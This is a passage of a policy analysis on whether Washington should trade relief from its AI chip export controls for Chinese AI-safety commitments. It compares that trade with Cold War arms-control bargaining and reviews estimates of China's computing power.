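If Washington wants to trade relief from the controls for a commitment from Beijing, it has to keep them in place until it gets one, because every chip it releases earlier leaves it with less to offer. A strategy of keeping China dependent requires early, large and steady sales, and needs no commitment in return. When Washington opened the route for H200 exports in January 2026, it asked the Chinese government for no promise about AI. That fits Lutnick's plan, but it leaves Washington with less to offer in the trade Mallaby proposes.

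The two approaches also call for different chips. To keep China dependent, Sacks and Lutnick wanted to sell older chips, good enough to compete with Huawei's but too weak to give away the American lead. Beijing is unlikely to accept limits on its AI companies in return for America's fourth-best chip, so a deal for such limits would probably have to include something better.

Sacks has made both arguments. In The Daily Wire's *Will President Trump Sell Advanced AI Chips to China*, he says that as long as the United States needs some things from China it will "have to reciprocate in some way", and then that selling a less current chip could take market share from Huawei. His first argument treats chips as something to trade, but not for cooperation on AI risk. If Washington eases controls as part of a trade deal, it can no longer offer that easing in exchange for a safety agreement.

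If China imported large numbers of chips as its reward for an agreement, the United States could then threaten to stop further deliveries, which would give China a reason to keep its word. Beijing would have to knowingly accept that dependence as part of the bargain.

### Whether the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance

Mark MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, called US export controls "a policy of the past". Writing on 13 November, days before the Shenzhen summit, he argued that Beijing does not want American chips in its AI industry because Washington could exploit them at any time, and that it prefers to back Huawei and accept weaker chips for a while. He thinks the controls only help the Chinese government's push for self-sufficiency. The state-run Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech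 progress* (2026) carried a similar prediction from Chinese experts ten days later, though Beijing would want Americans to believe this whether or not it was true.

MacCarthy offers this as a reason to relax the controls, but his account of Beijing's thinking does little to support Mallaby's or Huang's argument. A government that regards American chips as a vulnerability will not concede much to get them or let its companies come to depend on them.

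Opponents of chip sales reply that China wanted to make its own chips long before October 2022. The government set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, set targets for replacing imported components. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper from the conservative US think tank American Compass, places chips in a 25-year pattern that includes solar panels, electric vehicles and telecommunications. By its account, China admits foreign companies until it has absorbed their technology and then pushes them out. American executives promised in 1999 that market access would make China dependent on their products, and the paper argues that there is no reason to believe that promise now.

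China's policy of supporting its own chipmakers predates the controls, though the controls may have sped it up. If Huang's figure of 95 per cent is right, Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia for years while their government paid for an alternative. They had little reason to accept worse chips until Washington cut off the better ones. Selling to them again would not simply restore their old buying habits, because they now know the supply can stop. Nor does Beijing's policy seem to depend on whether the US sells. In December 2025, within days of Trump's decision to allow H200 exports, Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in new incentives for its own chipmakers.

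## The case for keeping chip controls out of the AI talks

Several American analysts want Washington to leave the chip controls out of its talks with Beijing on AI risk. In those talks, American officials would not offer to ease the controls, threaten new ones or discuss the subject at all. Analysts who disagree about the controls themselves share this view, including MacCarthy, who calls them a policy of the past, and McGuire, who wants them much tighter. Their main evidence is the May 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the two governments first tried to talk about AI risk.

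### What happened in Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the experts met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to the Chinese summary of the meeting, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs.

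Washington had tried to keep the controls off the agenda. Before the meeting, an American official ruled out bargaining over policies that protect American technology (South China Morning Post, 2024). According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe the same mismatch and say that the discussion veered into politics and trade.

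The governments' own summaries partly support this. In its summary, China said it had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI. It also called for the United Nations to lead on global AI governance, which could sideline the United States, as Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. The United States complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The two sides reaffirmed what their presidents had agreed at Woodside, but otherwise agreed only that AI brings both opportunities and risks. On the same day, the Biden administration announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors, which probably did not help the talks.

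The mismatch may have been smaller than later accounts suggest. China also sent its science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. These lists name agencies, so they do not show how many specialists attended. The complaint about restrictions takes up one sentence of the Chinese summary, so the claim that chips took over the meeting depends largely on later American accounts.

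The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years, partly because of chips. After Trump returned to office, his administration also showed little interest in reviving the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, and negotiations on AI centred on export controls and limits on computing power. But *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, credits the Geneva talks with leading to the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

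### Singer's narrower agenda

Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published his article the day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. He wanted Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it had in 2024. Under such a deal, the US would ease the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. He also considered a grand bargain to calm the whole AI competition unrealistic and undesirable.

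Singer thought talks could still go better than in Geneva because China had begun to invest in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. If Chinese researchers already take these risks seriously, Washington has less need to offer Beijing concessions in return for addressing them.

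Singer proposed that the two sides start with how to test models for extreme risks. Neither country has settled methods, and after a model is released, developers update it and users discover new abilities. Specialists could compare how they organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. Singer would not let them reveal how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could help someone cause harm. He wanted American officials to consult AI companies about what was safe to share, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

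People who have negotiated with Beijing are cautious even about agendas like this one. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, AI help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons ranked among the best topics to discuss. The sample was only thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials had seen many such talks fail.

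### Safety measures without a trade

In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander described how a dialogue without bargaining would work. Specialists from government agencies in both countries would meet regularly and compare ways of assessing and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make concessions in exchange for action by the other. If the governments wanted to discuss export controls, they would do it elsewhere.

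They specifically reject giving China more powerful chips in exchange for limits on its open-source models, a trade close to what Mallaby suggests. They also think Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, for example by pressing China to give up open-source models, because Beijing would see this as another form of export control.

Supporters of keeping chip controls out of the AI talks take the 2024 US–China statement on nuclear weapons as their model. They say each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of a nuclear launch and would have done so whatever the other decided. The two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

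MacCarthy and Schonander take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan, Singer's colleague at Carnegie. In his version, "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces the risks of its own AI because its national security requires it, whatever the other does, and talks help both do this better. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that a method that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system for registering and testing models, although he would not copy its censorship.

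Sheehan opposes trading chips for safety because AI safety is a complicated, changing problem, and a government that works on it only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want nothing but looser controls, he writes, "we should walk away". This is a good argument about testing, since a laboratory that ran tests only in exchange for chips could run poor ones and report that its models had passed. It applies less well to a promise not to publish the weights of certain models, because anyone could see if a company broke that promise, whatever its government's motive for making it.

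Sheehan also expects talks to give each country information about the other's safeguards. Without it, officials will assume that the other country has none and is racing ahead, and will hurry their own developers along. They cannot simply believe what their counterparts tell them, but Sheehan argues that after enough meetings, specialists can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued more bluntly that talks would help Washington understand Chinese vulnerabilities, and even how to exploit them, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That argument might lead Chinese officials to send diplomats rather than engineers.

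### Steps worth taking alone and steps that need a bargain

Parallel action is enough only if the safety measures that matter are ones each government would take anyway. Sharing test methods is mostly that kind of measure. Suppose American researchers found a better way to check whether a model could help someone design a dangerous virus. If Chinese developers used it, they would be less likely to release a model that terrorists could use against either country. The United States would benefit without receiving anything in return, as long as Chinese developers could not also learn from the test how to build the dangerous ability. China would have reason to use the test even if American companies did not. The same reasoning led Washington to cooperate with Moscow on coded locks for nuclear weapons.

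Slowing AI development is different. Suppose both governments believed they would be safer if each held back its most capable systems for a year. If only the United States did so, China could catch up or pull ahead, and if only China did so, it would fall further behind. Each might therefore carry on, even though both would prefer a joint slowdown. Amodei's plan has the same problem once American companies have used up their lead.

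MacCarthy and Schonander exclude from the dialogue any agreement in which one side restrains AI development only because the other has agreed to do the same. Others want the subject on the agenda, including the Center for American Progress, a liberal US think tank. In September 2026 it published a report titled *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI Dialogue*.

A joint slowdown would not have to involve chips. Each side could restrain itself in exchange for the other's restraint, as in the ABM Treaty, under which both superpowers accepted the same limits on missile defence. But China is behind. The Soviet Union turned down President Johnson's proposed nuclear freeze while it was catching up, and Beijing might likewise refuse to stop where it is unless it got something extra. Access to chips would be an obvious request. Washington therefore loses little by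 excluding chips while the talks are about testing, but excluding them could prevent an agreement if AI becomes dangerous enough that both countries need to slow down. Sheehan accepts that his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case the two governments would have to adapt quickly.

### Whether Beijing will keep the subjects apart

Washington cannot settle the agenda alone, and Chinese officials often discuss AI safety and American restrictions together. In July 2026, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and, in the same remarks, opposed "overstretching the national security concept" (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). At the end of August, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster set out terms for the coming talks, calling for a clear line between real security threats and "mere technological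 competition" (Bloomberg, 2026, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*). Thorbecke, who also wants chips kept out of the talks, took such warnings as a sign that Beijing fears AI safety will become another excuse for containing China.

Beijing reacted more sharply when Washington tightened its rules on chip exports and remote access just before the Shenzhen summit in November. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the new rules "economic coercion" and said they went against the two countries' common understandings. The commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

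The structure of the dialogue also connects chip controls and AI. Kimmel argues that export controls should stay in economic channels, but the AI talks of September 2026 took place in one. China's commerce ministry said they were held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Washington accepted this arrangement, and Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, agreed to set up the AI dialogue. Officials who discuss tariffs, rare earths and AI in the same meetings can easily trade concessions on one for concessions on another.

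During the Cold War, it could be hard to keep one negotiation separate from the rest of the rivalry. President Carter wanted the Senate to judge SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, on its merits. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, in the same week that he stopped grain sales. The treaty never came into force, but both governments largely kept to its limits for several years because each still saw an advantage in them.

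Supporters of separate talks can reply that Beijing complains about the controls but cooperates anyway. None of these Chinese statements made looser chip controls a condition for cooperating on AI risk. The August post asked instead for proof that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Some Chinese experts separate chips from AI risk much as Singer does. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University distinguishes competition over chips and models from shared risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI agents, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in Concordia AI's newsletter, wants cooperation confined to high-risk issues. She adds that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States had defined alone.

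The Shenzhen summit tested this reply. A few days earlier, MacCarthy had predicted that the AI dialogue would survive tighter controls, while Thorbecke thought the scandal over Jensen Huang had ended what hope there was. Xi met Trump as planned, two days after Beijing condemned the new rules. They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. MacCarthy was right that the two governments would keep talking. But this promise required little of Beijing, and it is weak evidence of whether China would slow its AI companies without asking for chips in return.

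## How withholding a product differs from building a weapon

If China asked for chips in return for slowing its AI companies, Washington would be bargaining with a restriction it had imposed years earlier. Cold War negotiators usually bargained with an unfinished weapon, such as the Pershing II before 1983. For several reasons, stopping work on a weapon is an easier concession to make than lifting a restriction.

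### Threats and promises

Thomas Schelling (1980), an American economist who helped to shape arms control theory, set out the basic difference between threats and promises in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A threat burdens its maker when it fails, because the maker then has to carry it out, whereas a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, because the other side has done its part and expects the maker to deliver. Promising too much is therefore riskier than threatening too much, since a threat of enormous harm never has to be carried out if it works, but a successful promise has to be kept in full even if a smaller one would have been enough.

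An unfinished weapon is a threat its owner can still withdraw. If the rival accepts limits, the owner stops building and saves the rest of the money. An export control in force is already hurting China, so to bargain with it, Washington has to promise to lift the control and keep it lifted for as long as the deal lasts.

Schelling classed a punishment that continues until the victim gives in as a kind of threat. In his 1971 article *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, the political scientist David Baldwin objected that this confuses two steps. He imagined someone rocking a boat to make a companion row. The rocking is a punishment, but the offer to stop is a promise, and it is attractive only because the boat is already rocking. For Baldwin, something counts as a reward or a punishment depending on what the other side expected when the offer was made. Chinese companies have planned around the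 chip controls since 2022, so by his definition an offer to lift them is a promise.

Whether a threat or a promise is the better tool depends partly on how likely it is to fail. Suppose that Chinese cooperation is worth 1 to Washington, and that an attempt to get it fails with probability P. Suppose also that Washington would lose Y by carrying out a threat and C by keeping a promise. By Schelling's formula, the expected value of the threat is 1 − P − PY. The expected value of the promise is (1 − P)(1 − C). If Y and C are both 0.5, a 20 per cent chance of failure makes the threat worth 0.7 and the promise 0.4. At 80 per cent, the threat is worth −0.2 and the promise 0.1. Baldwin concluded more generally that governments have more reason to use promises when they expect to fail.

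McGuire expects Beijing to refuse any limits that would slow its AI development. If he is right, Washington would give up little by offering chips, because it would deliver none after a refusal. But the offer would still carry a political risk. Baldwin observed that leaders who offer rewards risk looking weak at home and abroad, while threats have come to suggest courage. A president who offered chips and was turned down would take that risk and get nothing in return.

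### Who pays while there is no deal

A government that builds a weapon to trade away has to keep paying for it until it reaches a deal. Congress had to fund Safeguard year after year, and nearly refused. The rival also faces a deadline, because its position will worsen when the weapon becomes operational. NATO announced its missiles four years before deploying them, which gave Moscow such a deadline.

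Without a deal on chips, the controls continue. Chinese companies keep working with fewer or worse chips, and Nvidia and its competitors keep losing sales. The US government pays little beyond the cost of enforcement, so it can hold out much longer than it could with an expensive weapon, and it doesn't have to win a yearly budget vote. But Beijing has no deadline for settling. It has already adjusted to the initial disruption and can use the time to look for substitutes.

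Some of the losses to the United States are harder to see. Rhodium Group points out that Americans who favour strict controls are giving up revenue from China and, if they also want guardrails on AI, some speed in developing it. They accept both losses to protect the American lead.

### What each concession does to the rival

When the United States destroyed its Pershing II missiles, the Soviet Union became safer but gained no new ability to attack. Selling AI chips to China, by contrast, would add to its computing power. American officials who consider Chinese AI a military danger would have to accept more of that danger to get a deal.

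*The Purposes of Arms Control* describes stability as one purpose, which negotiators pursue by limiting weapons that would tempt either side to strike first. Missile defence was such a weapon, because a country that could shoot down most of the missiles its rival had left after a first strike might risk attacking. Each superpower gained from limiting its own defences because doing so made the other less nervous. Another purpose is advantage, or keeping dangerous technology away from a rival. The chip controls already serve that purpose, and relaxing them would work against it. Apart from the money its companies earned, the United States would gain only from what China gave in return.

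If Washington wants China to develop its most capable AI more slowly, offering chips in a deal would also work against that goal, because chips are the main input for developing it faster. The deal would have to restrict how Chinese companies used the chips, or slow their most advanced work by more than the chips sped it up.

An AI chip is a less direct danger than a missile, though. Most chips in a commercial data centre run services such as chatbots, video recommendations and coding tools, and a sale of ten thousand would add little to what a country with millions could do. Schelling noted that promises are wasteful when the only favour available is larger than necessary and impossible to divide. Washington could avoid this problem by limiting the number and quality of chips it allows companies to sell, or by approving deliveries in stages.

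### Chips that Washington cannot take back

A government that scraps a weapon can build it again. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it, and within three weeks tested a cruise missile that the treaty had banned. Rebuilding the whole missile force would have taken years and a lot of money, but American engineers still knew how to build the missiles.

A seller can't undo a delivery in the same way. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, estimated how many AI chips China would have by the end of 2025. Its total of about 4.6 million included 790,000 Nvidia A800 and H800 chips, which Chinese companies had bought before Washington banned their export to China in 2023. Two years after the ban, these chips still made up about a sixth of the total. The estimate counts chips sold,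 and some may have failed or gone out of use. But large American cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, so it is reasonable to expect most AI chips to work for several years.

Those years would matter if China broke an agreement, because Chinese companies would keep the chips and any models they had already trained on them. The old chips would fall behind as newer ones came out, but they would still run.

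Nuclear exports are a closer parallel to chip controls than missiles are. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes. India used the reactor to make plutonium for its first nuclear test, in May 1974. Canada then cut off nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor.

China's risk would be that it carried out its side of the bargain first, by holding back a model or opening a data centre to inspectors, and a new president then stopped the sales. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Three years later President Trump withdrew from the agreement and brought the sanctions back, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

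### What makes a promise to stop believable

In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the closing chapter of a book on coercion, the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that pressure often fails because the target doubts it will ever end. A target will concede only if it believes its own behaviour decides whether the pain continues. Pauly describes three ways a government can undermine that belief.

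A target may doubt that giving in will end its punishment. The state imposing the punishment can attach it to several demands. South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders thought that sanctions would continue over apartheid in any case. The state can also lose control of allies or politicians at home who want the punishment to continue, or learn something from the target's concessions that makes it demand more. Iraq stopped making concessions over its weapons programmes in the 1990s, once Saddam Hussein had decided that nothing he did would get the sanctions lifted.

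Pauly's discussion of Japan in 1941 is especially relevant because the United States was withholding a product. American oil made up about 80 per cent of Japan's supply when President Franklin Roosevelt cut it off. In late August the Japanese ambassador offered concessions, and Roosevelt answered with two more conditions. The talks reopened in November and, by Pauly's account, came close to a deal until Washington presented ten further demands on the 26th. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor eleven days later. Historians disagree about how much Japan would have conceded, and its government had its own reasons for war. But its leaders had concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and that their country would grow weaker while they waited.

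China's position is much less desperate, because its stock of AI chips is growing despite the controls. But all three of Pauly's problems apply. When Washington introduced the controls in 2022, it cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, among other reasons, and made no demand about AI risk. Beijing could reasonably doubt that an agreement on AI risk would settle Washington's other complaints. Congress can pass new restrictions against a president's wishes. And if China opened its data centres to inspectors, they might find a cluster that Washington had not known about, which would give Washington a reason to tighten the controls.

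Pauly attributes the 2015 agreement with Iran to steps that addressed these problems. The Obama administration separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, and legislation limited Congress's role in granting relief. These steps were enough to get Iran to sign, though they could not bind the next president.

### How each side can check

The INF Treaty needed an elaborate inspection system. According to Woolf, inspectors could visit the places where each country assembled, stored, repaired and destroyed its missiles, and they kept a permanent watch at the gates of one assembly plant in each country. Without such access, the Soviet Union could not have been sure that the United States was destroying all the missiles it had promised to.

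Chip sales are easier for the buyer to check. Chinese companies would know how many chips had arrived and could test how well they worked. Beijing would only have to make sure that Washington promised actual deliveries, because under a looser licensing rule American officials could still delay or refuse each application.

Washington would find it much harder to check China's half of the bargain. CSIS suggests that China could hide large groups of AI chips at sites that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters or industrial parks near hydroelectric dams. It expects the United States to discover major Chinese advances one or two years late. This forecast about Chinese behaviour is untested. The problem would exist whatever Washington offered in return, but it is worse when the offer is chips. If China cheated from the start and Washington took two years to find out, China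 could keep two years of deliveries.

| | Stopping an unfinished weapon | Lifting a chip control already in force |
|---|---|---|
| Type of commitment | Withdrawing a threat | Making a promise and keeping it |
| Cost while there is no deal | The builder pays for the weapon | Chinese companies lack chips and American sellers lose revenue |
| Effect of the concession | Removes a danger to the rival | Adds to the rival's computing power |
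| If the deal collapses | The builder can start again | The seller can stop deliveries but cannot recover the chips |
| Checking the concession | Requires inspectors or satellites | The buyer can count what arrives |

### Threats to tighten the controls

The table compares a future weapon with an existing control. A control that Washington has only threatened or barely begun to apply is much more like a weapon under construction. China would be trying to prevent a loss, and Washington could drop the control without supplying anything it had previously withheld.

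The Affiliates Rule was of this kind. The United States suspended it after six weeks "in return for" a pause in China's rare earth licensing, as Treasury Secretary Bessent put it in a Fox Business interview quoted by Kharon. China had announced those restrictions ten days after the American rule. Each government gave up a measure less than two months old, and the older controls on AI chips stayed in place. Hayes described the same pattern in the 1970s, when new bargaining chips cancelled each other out and left the existing arsenals intact.

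Washington also kept the option of reinstating the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the pause from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. At the same time, China extended several of its own suspensions by two months, including those of tariffs and of export controls on 16 American organisations, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). Short renewals let each side keep its threat. They would work less well in a bargain over AI chips, because chips delivered during one renewal would still be in China after the next one failed.

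A threat to tighten the AI chip controls could be substantial. Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington enforced its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the compute gap in 2027 would be 12x instead of 6x. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced computing power by renting it abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Before November 2026, Washington could have threatened to cut off a major source of supply unless Beijing made a commitment on AI risk. It issued the remote access rule without asking for one, which turned a possible threat into another existing control. The remaining threat is to enforce that rule strictly.

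American officials are still making threats about chips. On 29 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told CNN that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Beijing could try to avoid this by stopping the smugglers, but the threat is unrelated to AI risk. On the same day Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, predicted that both parties would support new legislation on chip exports in the next Congress. If Beijing expects tighter controls whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions to avoid them.

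Schelling considered a similar danger, that one side might carry out a threat by accident before the other could comply. He compared it to a guard dog that sometimes bites passers-by. The more likely such accidents are, the less a threat is worth making. The risk is considerable in Washington, where several agencies and Congress can each restrict exports. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, and that different American agencies had "different practices".

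### Data centres as the closer match to a weapons programme

Besides withholding chips from China, the United States is building up its own computing power, which can also be compared with building a weapon. A CSIS paper describes the export controls as half of a strategy that limits the chips China can get while using industrial policy and partnerships abroad to add to American computing power. The paper projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025, about three times China's total, and that the real advantage would be larger because the American chips were better.

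Because the compute gap is a ratio, the United States can widen it by building more computing capacity or by restricting China's supply. The ratio would rise from about three to about six if the United States doubled its 14.3 million chips while China's total stayed the same, or if controls cut China's total in half while the US total stayed the same. As concessions, however, the two differ, because easing controls adds to China's computing power, while slowing construction only requires Washington to forgo some of its own.

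American data centres therefore resemble the Pershing II much more closely than the controls do. They cost money, take years to finish and add to American capability, and a rival can watch them being built. China has reason to want limits on them, and an agreement could cap the largest training runs in both countries, much as the ABM Treaty capped missile defence. Weapons lose value over time, as data centres do. The United States closed its Safeguard site soon after finishing it because the system "proved not to be cost effective", in Woolf's words.

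CSIS thinks China can already gather enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs, which use about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as these runs grow to several hundred thousand. It expects this approach to fail by about 2030, when training a single leading model could take millions of chips. On this view, the controls hurt China mainly because American companies keep raising the number of chips that a leading model needs. If the United States agreed to stop raising it, smuggled, domestic and older chips would bring China closer to the leading models. Relief from the controls would then be worth less to Beijing, so Washington could not offer both the limit and the relief at full value.

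The data-centre build-out has a weakness as a bargaining chip, because it is hard to believe that a deal would stop it. NATO announced its missiles together with an offer to negotiate limits on them, but Washington has made no similar offer about data centres. Private companies are building them for their customers and for profit, so it is easy to believe that construction will continue without a deal. A promise to cap the largest training runs would be more believable, since it would leave the rest of the companies' business alone.

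### Whether the existing controls are "priced in"

Some supporters of the controls argue that most of the diplomatic damage is already done, since the United States first imposed them in 2022 and tightened them in the following years. They say that easing the controls now would not win back China's trust and would give up the advantage for which Washington accepted that damage.

Beijing has recently reacted most strongly when Washington has added new controls. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 after the Biden administration widened the controls, and it threatened countermeasures over the remote access rule in November 2026. A week after that threat, however, it extended its pause on the minerals ban. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce, while retaining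 "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further. China seems to tolerate the older rules, but each new one risks further retaliation. Since Washington has to keep amending the controls to close gaps, it can't assume that the retaliation is over.

The second part of the argument is weaker. If China has adjusted its plans to the controls, it expects them to continue, so lifting them would leave it better off than it expected, which is a reward by Baldwin's definition. A separate argument is that lifting the controls might be worth less to China because it has found substitutes.

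It is less certain that relief would bring goodwill. Baldwin wrote that punishments leave a "scar effect", making the target less willing to cooperate later, and one concession is unlikely to erase four years of resentment. Critics of the "priced in" argument answer that trust can partly recover. When President Trump withdrew some of his tariffs in April 2025, share prices regained some of their losses, although investors had learned that he might change his mind again. Governments have longer memories than investors, and China's position on AI risk did not visibly change after Washington opened the way for H200 exports in January 2026. Washington had not asked for a change, so this shows only that it can't count on a favour in return for an unconditional concession.

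Both sides of this argument overestimate how much goodwill a bargain needs. The United States and China deeply distrusted each other when the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China easing its restrictions on rare earths. They could still make the deal because each could see what it was getting and could restore its own restrictions if the other backed out.

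## How fast controls lose value as China finds substitutes

Beijing will make concessions for relief from the chip controls only if the controls still hurt China when the deal is made. They hurt less as Chinese companies find substitutes for the chips they can't buy. These companies can use Chinese-made chips, get more out of each chip, rent American chips abroad or smuggle them in. Washington can reduce renting and smuggling by enforcing its rules, but it can't reverse China's progress in making better chips or training models more efficiently.

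### Where China's computing power comes from

Analysts compare AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would perform as many operations per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the chips Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled or rented, mostly up to the end of 2025, were equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That is roughly an eighth of the world's supply.

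| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |

A companion ChinaTalk article also reached about 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing power China would need to train and run its models. The two analysts compared figures only after they had finished, though one warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The unit also ignores memory and software. Nvidia's H20, for example, scores poorly on it but is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model.

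If the central estimates are right, about half of China's computing power came from renting and smuggling, the two routes that Washington can still curb.

### Chinese-made chips

In May 2026 McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms that year. The table shows a much larger Chinese share, but the two figures are compatible because the table covers several years of production. Some of the Huawei chips it counts also contain processors that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly produced for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

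In a paper for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, David Feith cites a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress. In that estimate, US production in 2026 is equivalent to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei's is equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000, or 1 to 2 per cent of the US total.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire forecast the total computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei would make. He multiplied the performance of each chip, taken from the companies' published roadmaps, by the number each company might make. In one scenario, he assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's total would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia was improving its chips and making more of them. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful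 as Huawei's at the time, and he expected it to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027.

McGuire attributes this to the controls on chipmaking tools. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is stuck with a production process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor), which the United States restricted in December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processors in 2025 but only enough memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

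Huawei has since brought its plans forward. McGuire expected its Ascend 960, the first Huawei chip to outperform Nvidia's H200, in the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026 the company announced one version for the first quarter of 2027 and another for the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the version for training models will arrive three quarters early, but that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The earlier launch would narrow the gap in quality sooner than McGuire forecast, but it does not show that Huawei can close the much larger gap in quantity.

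Chinese sources are also cautious about quantity. Tao, writing in the state-run Global Times, reported that SMIC's monthly capacity had grown by about a tenth in the year to September 2026. That figure covers all of SMIC's chips, most of which are unrelated to AI. Xiang Ligang, the commentator who criticised Amodei's plan, told the paper that China still lacked the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

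### The supercomputer block of 2015

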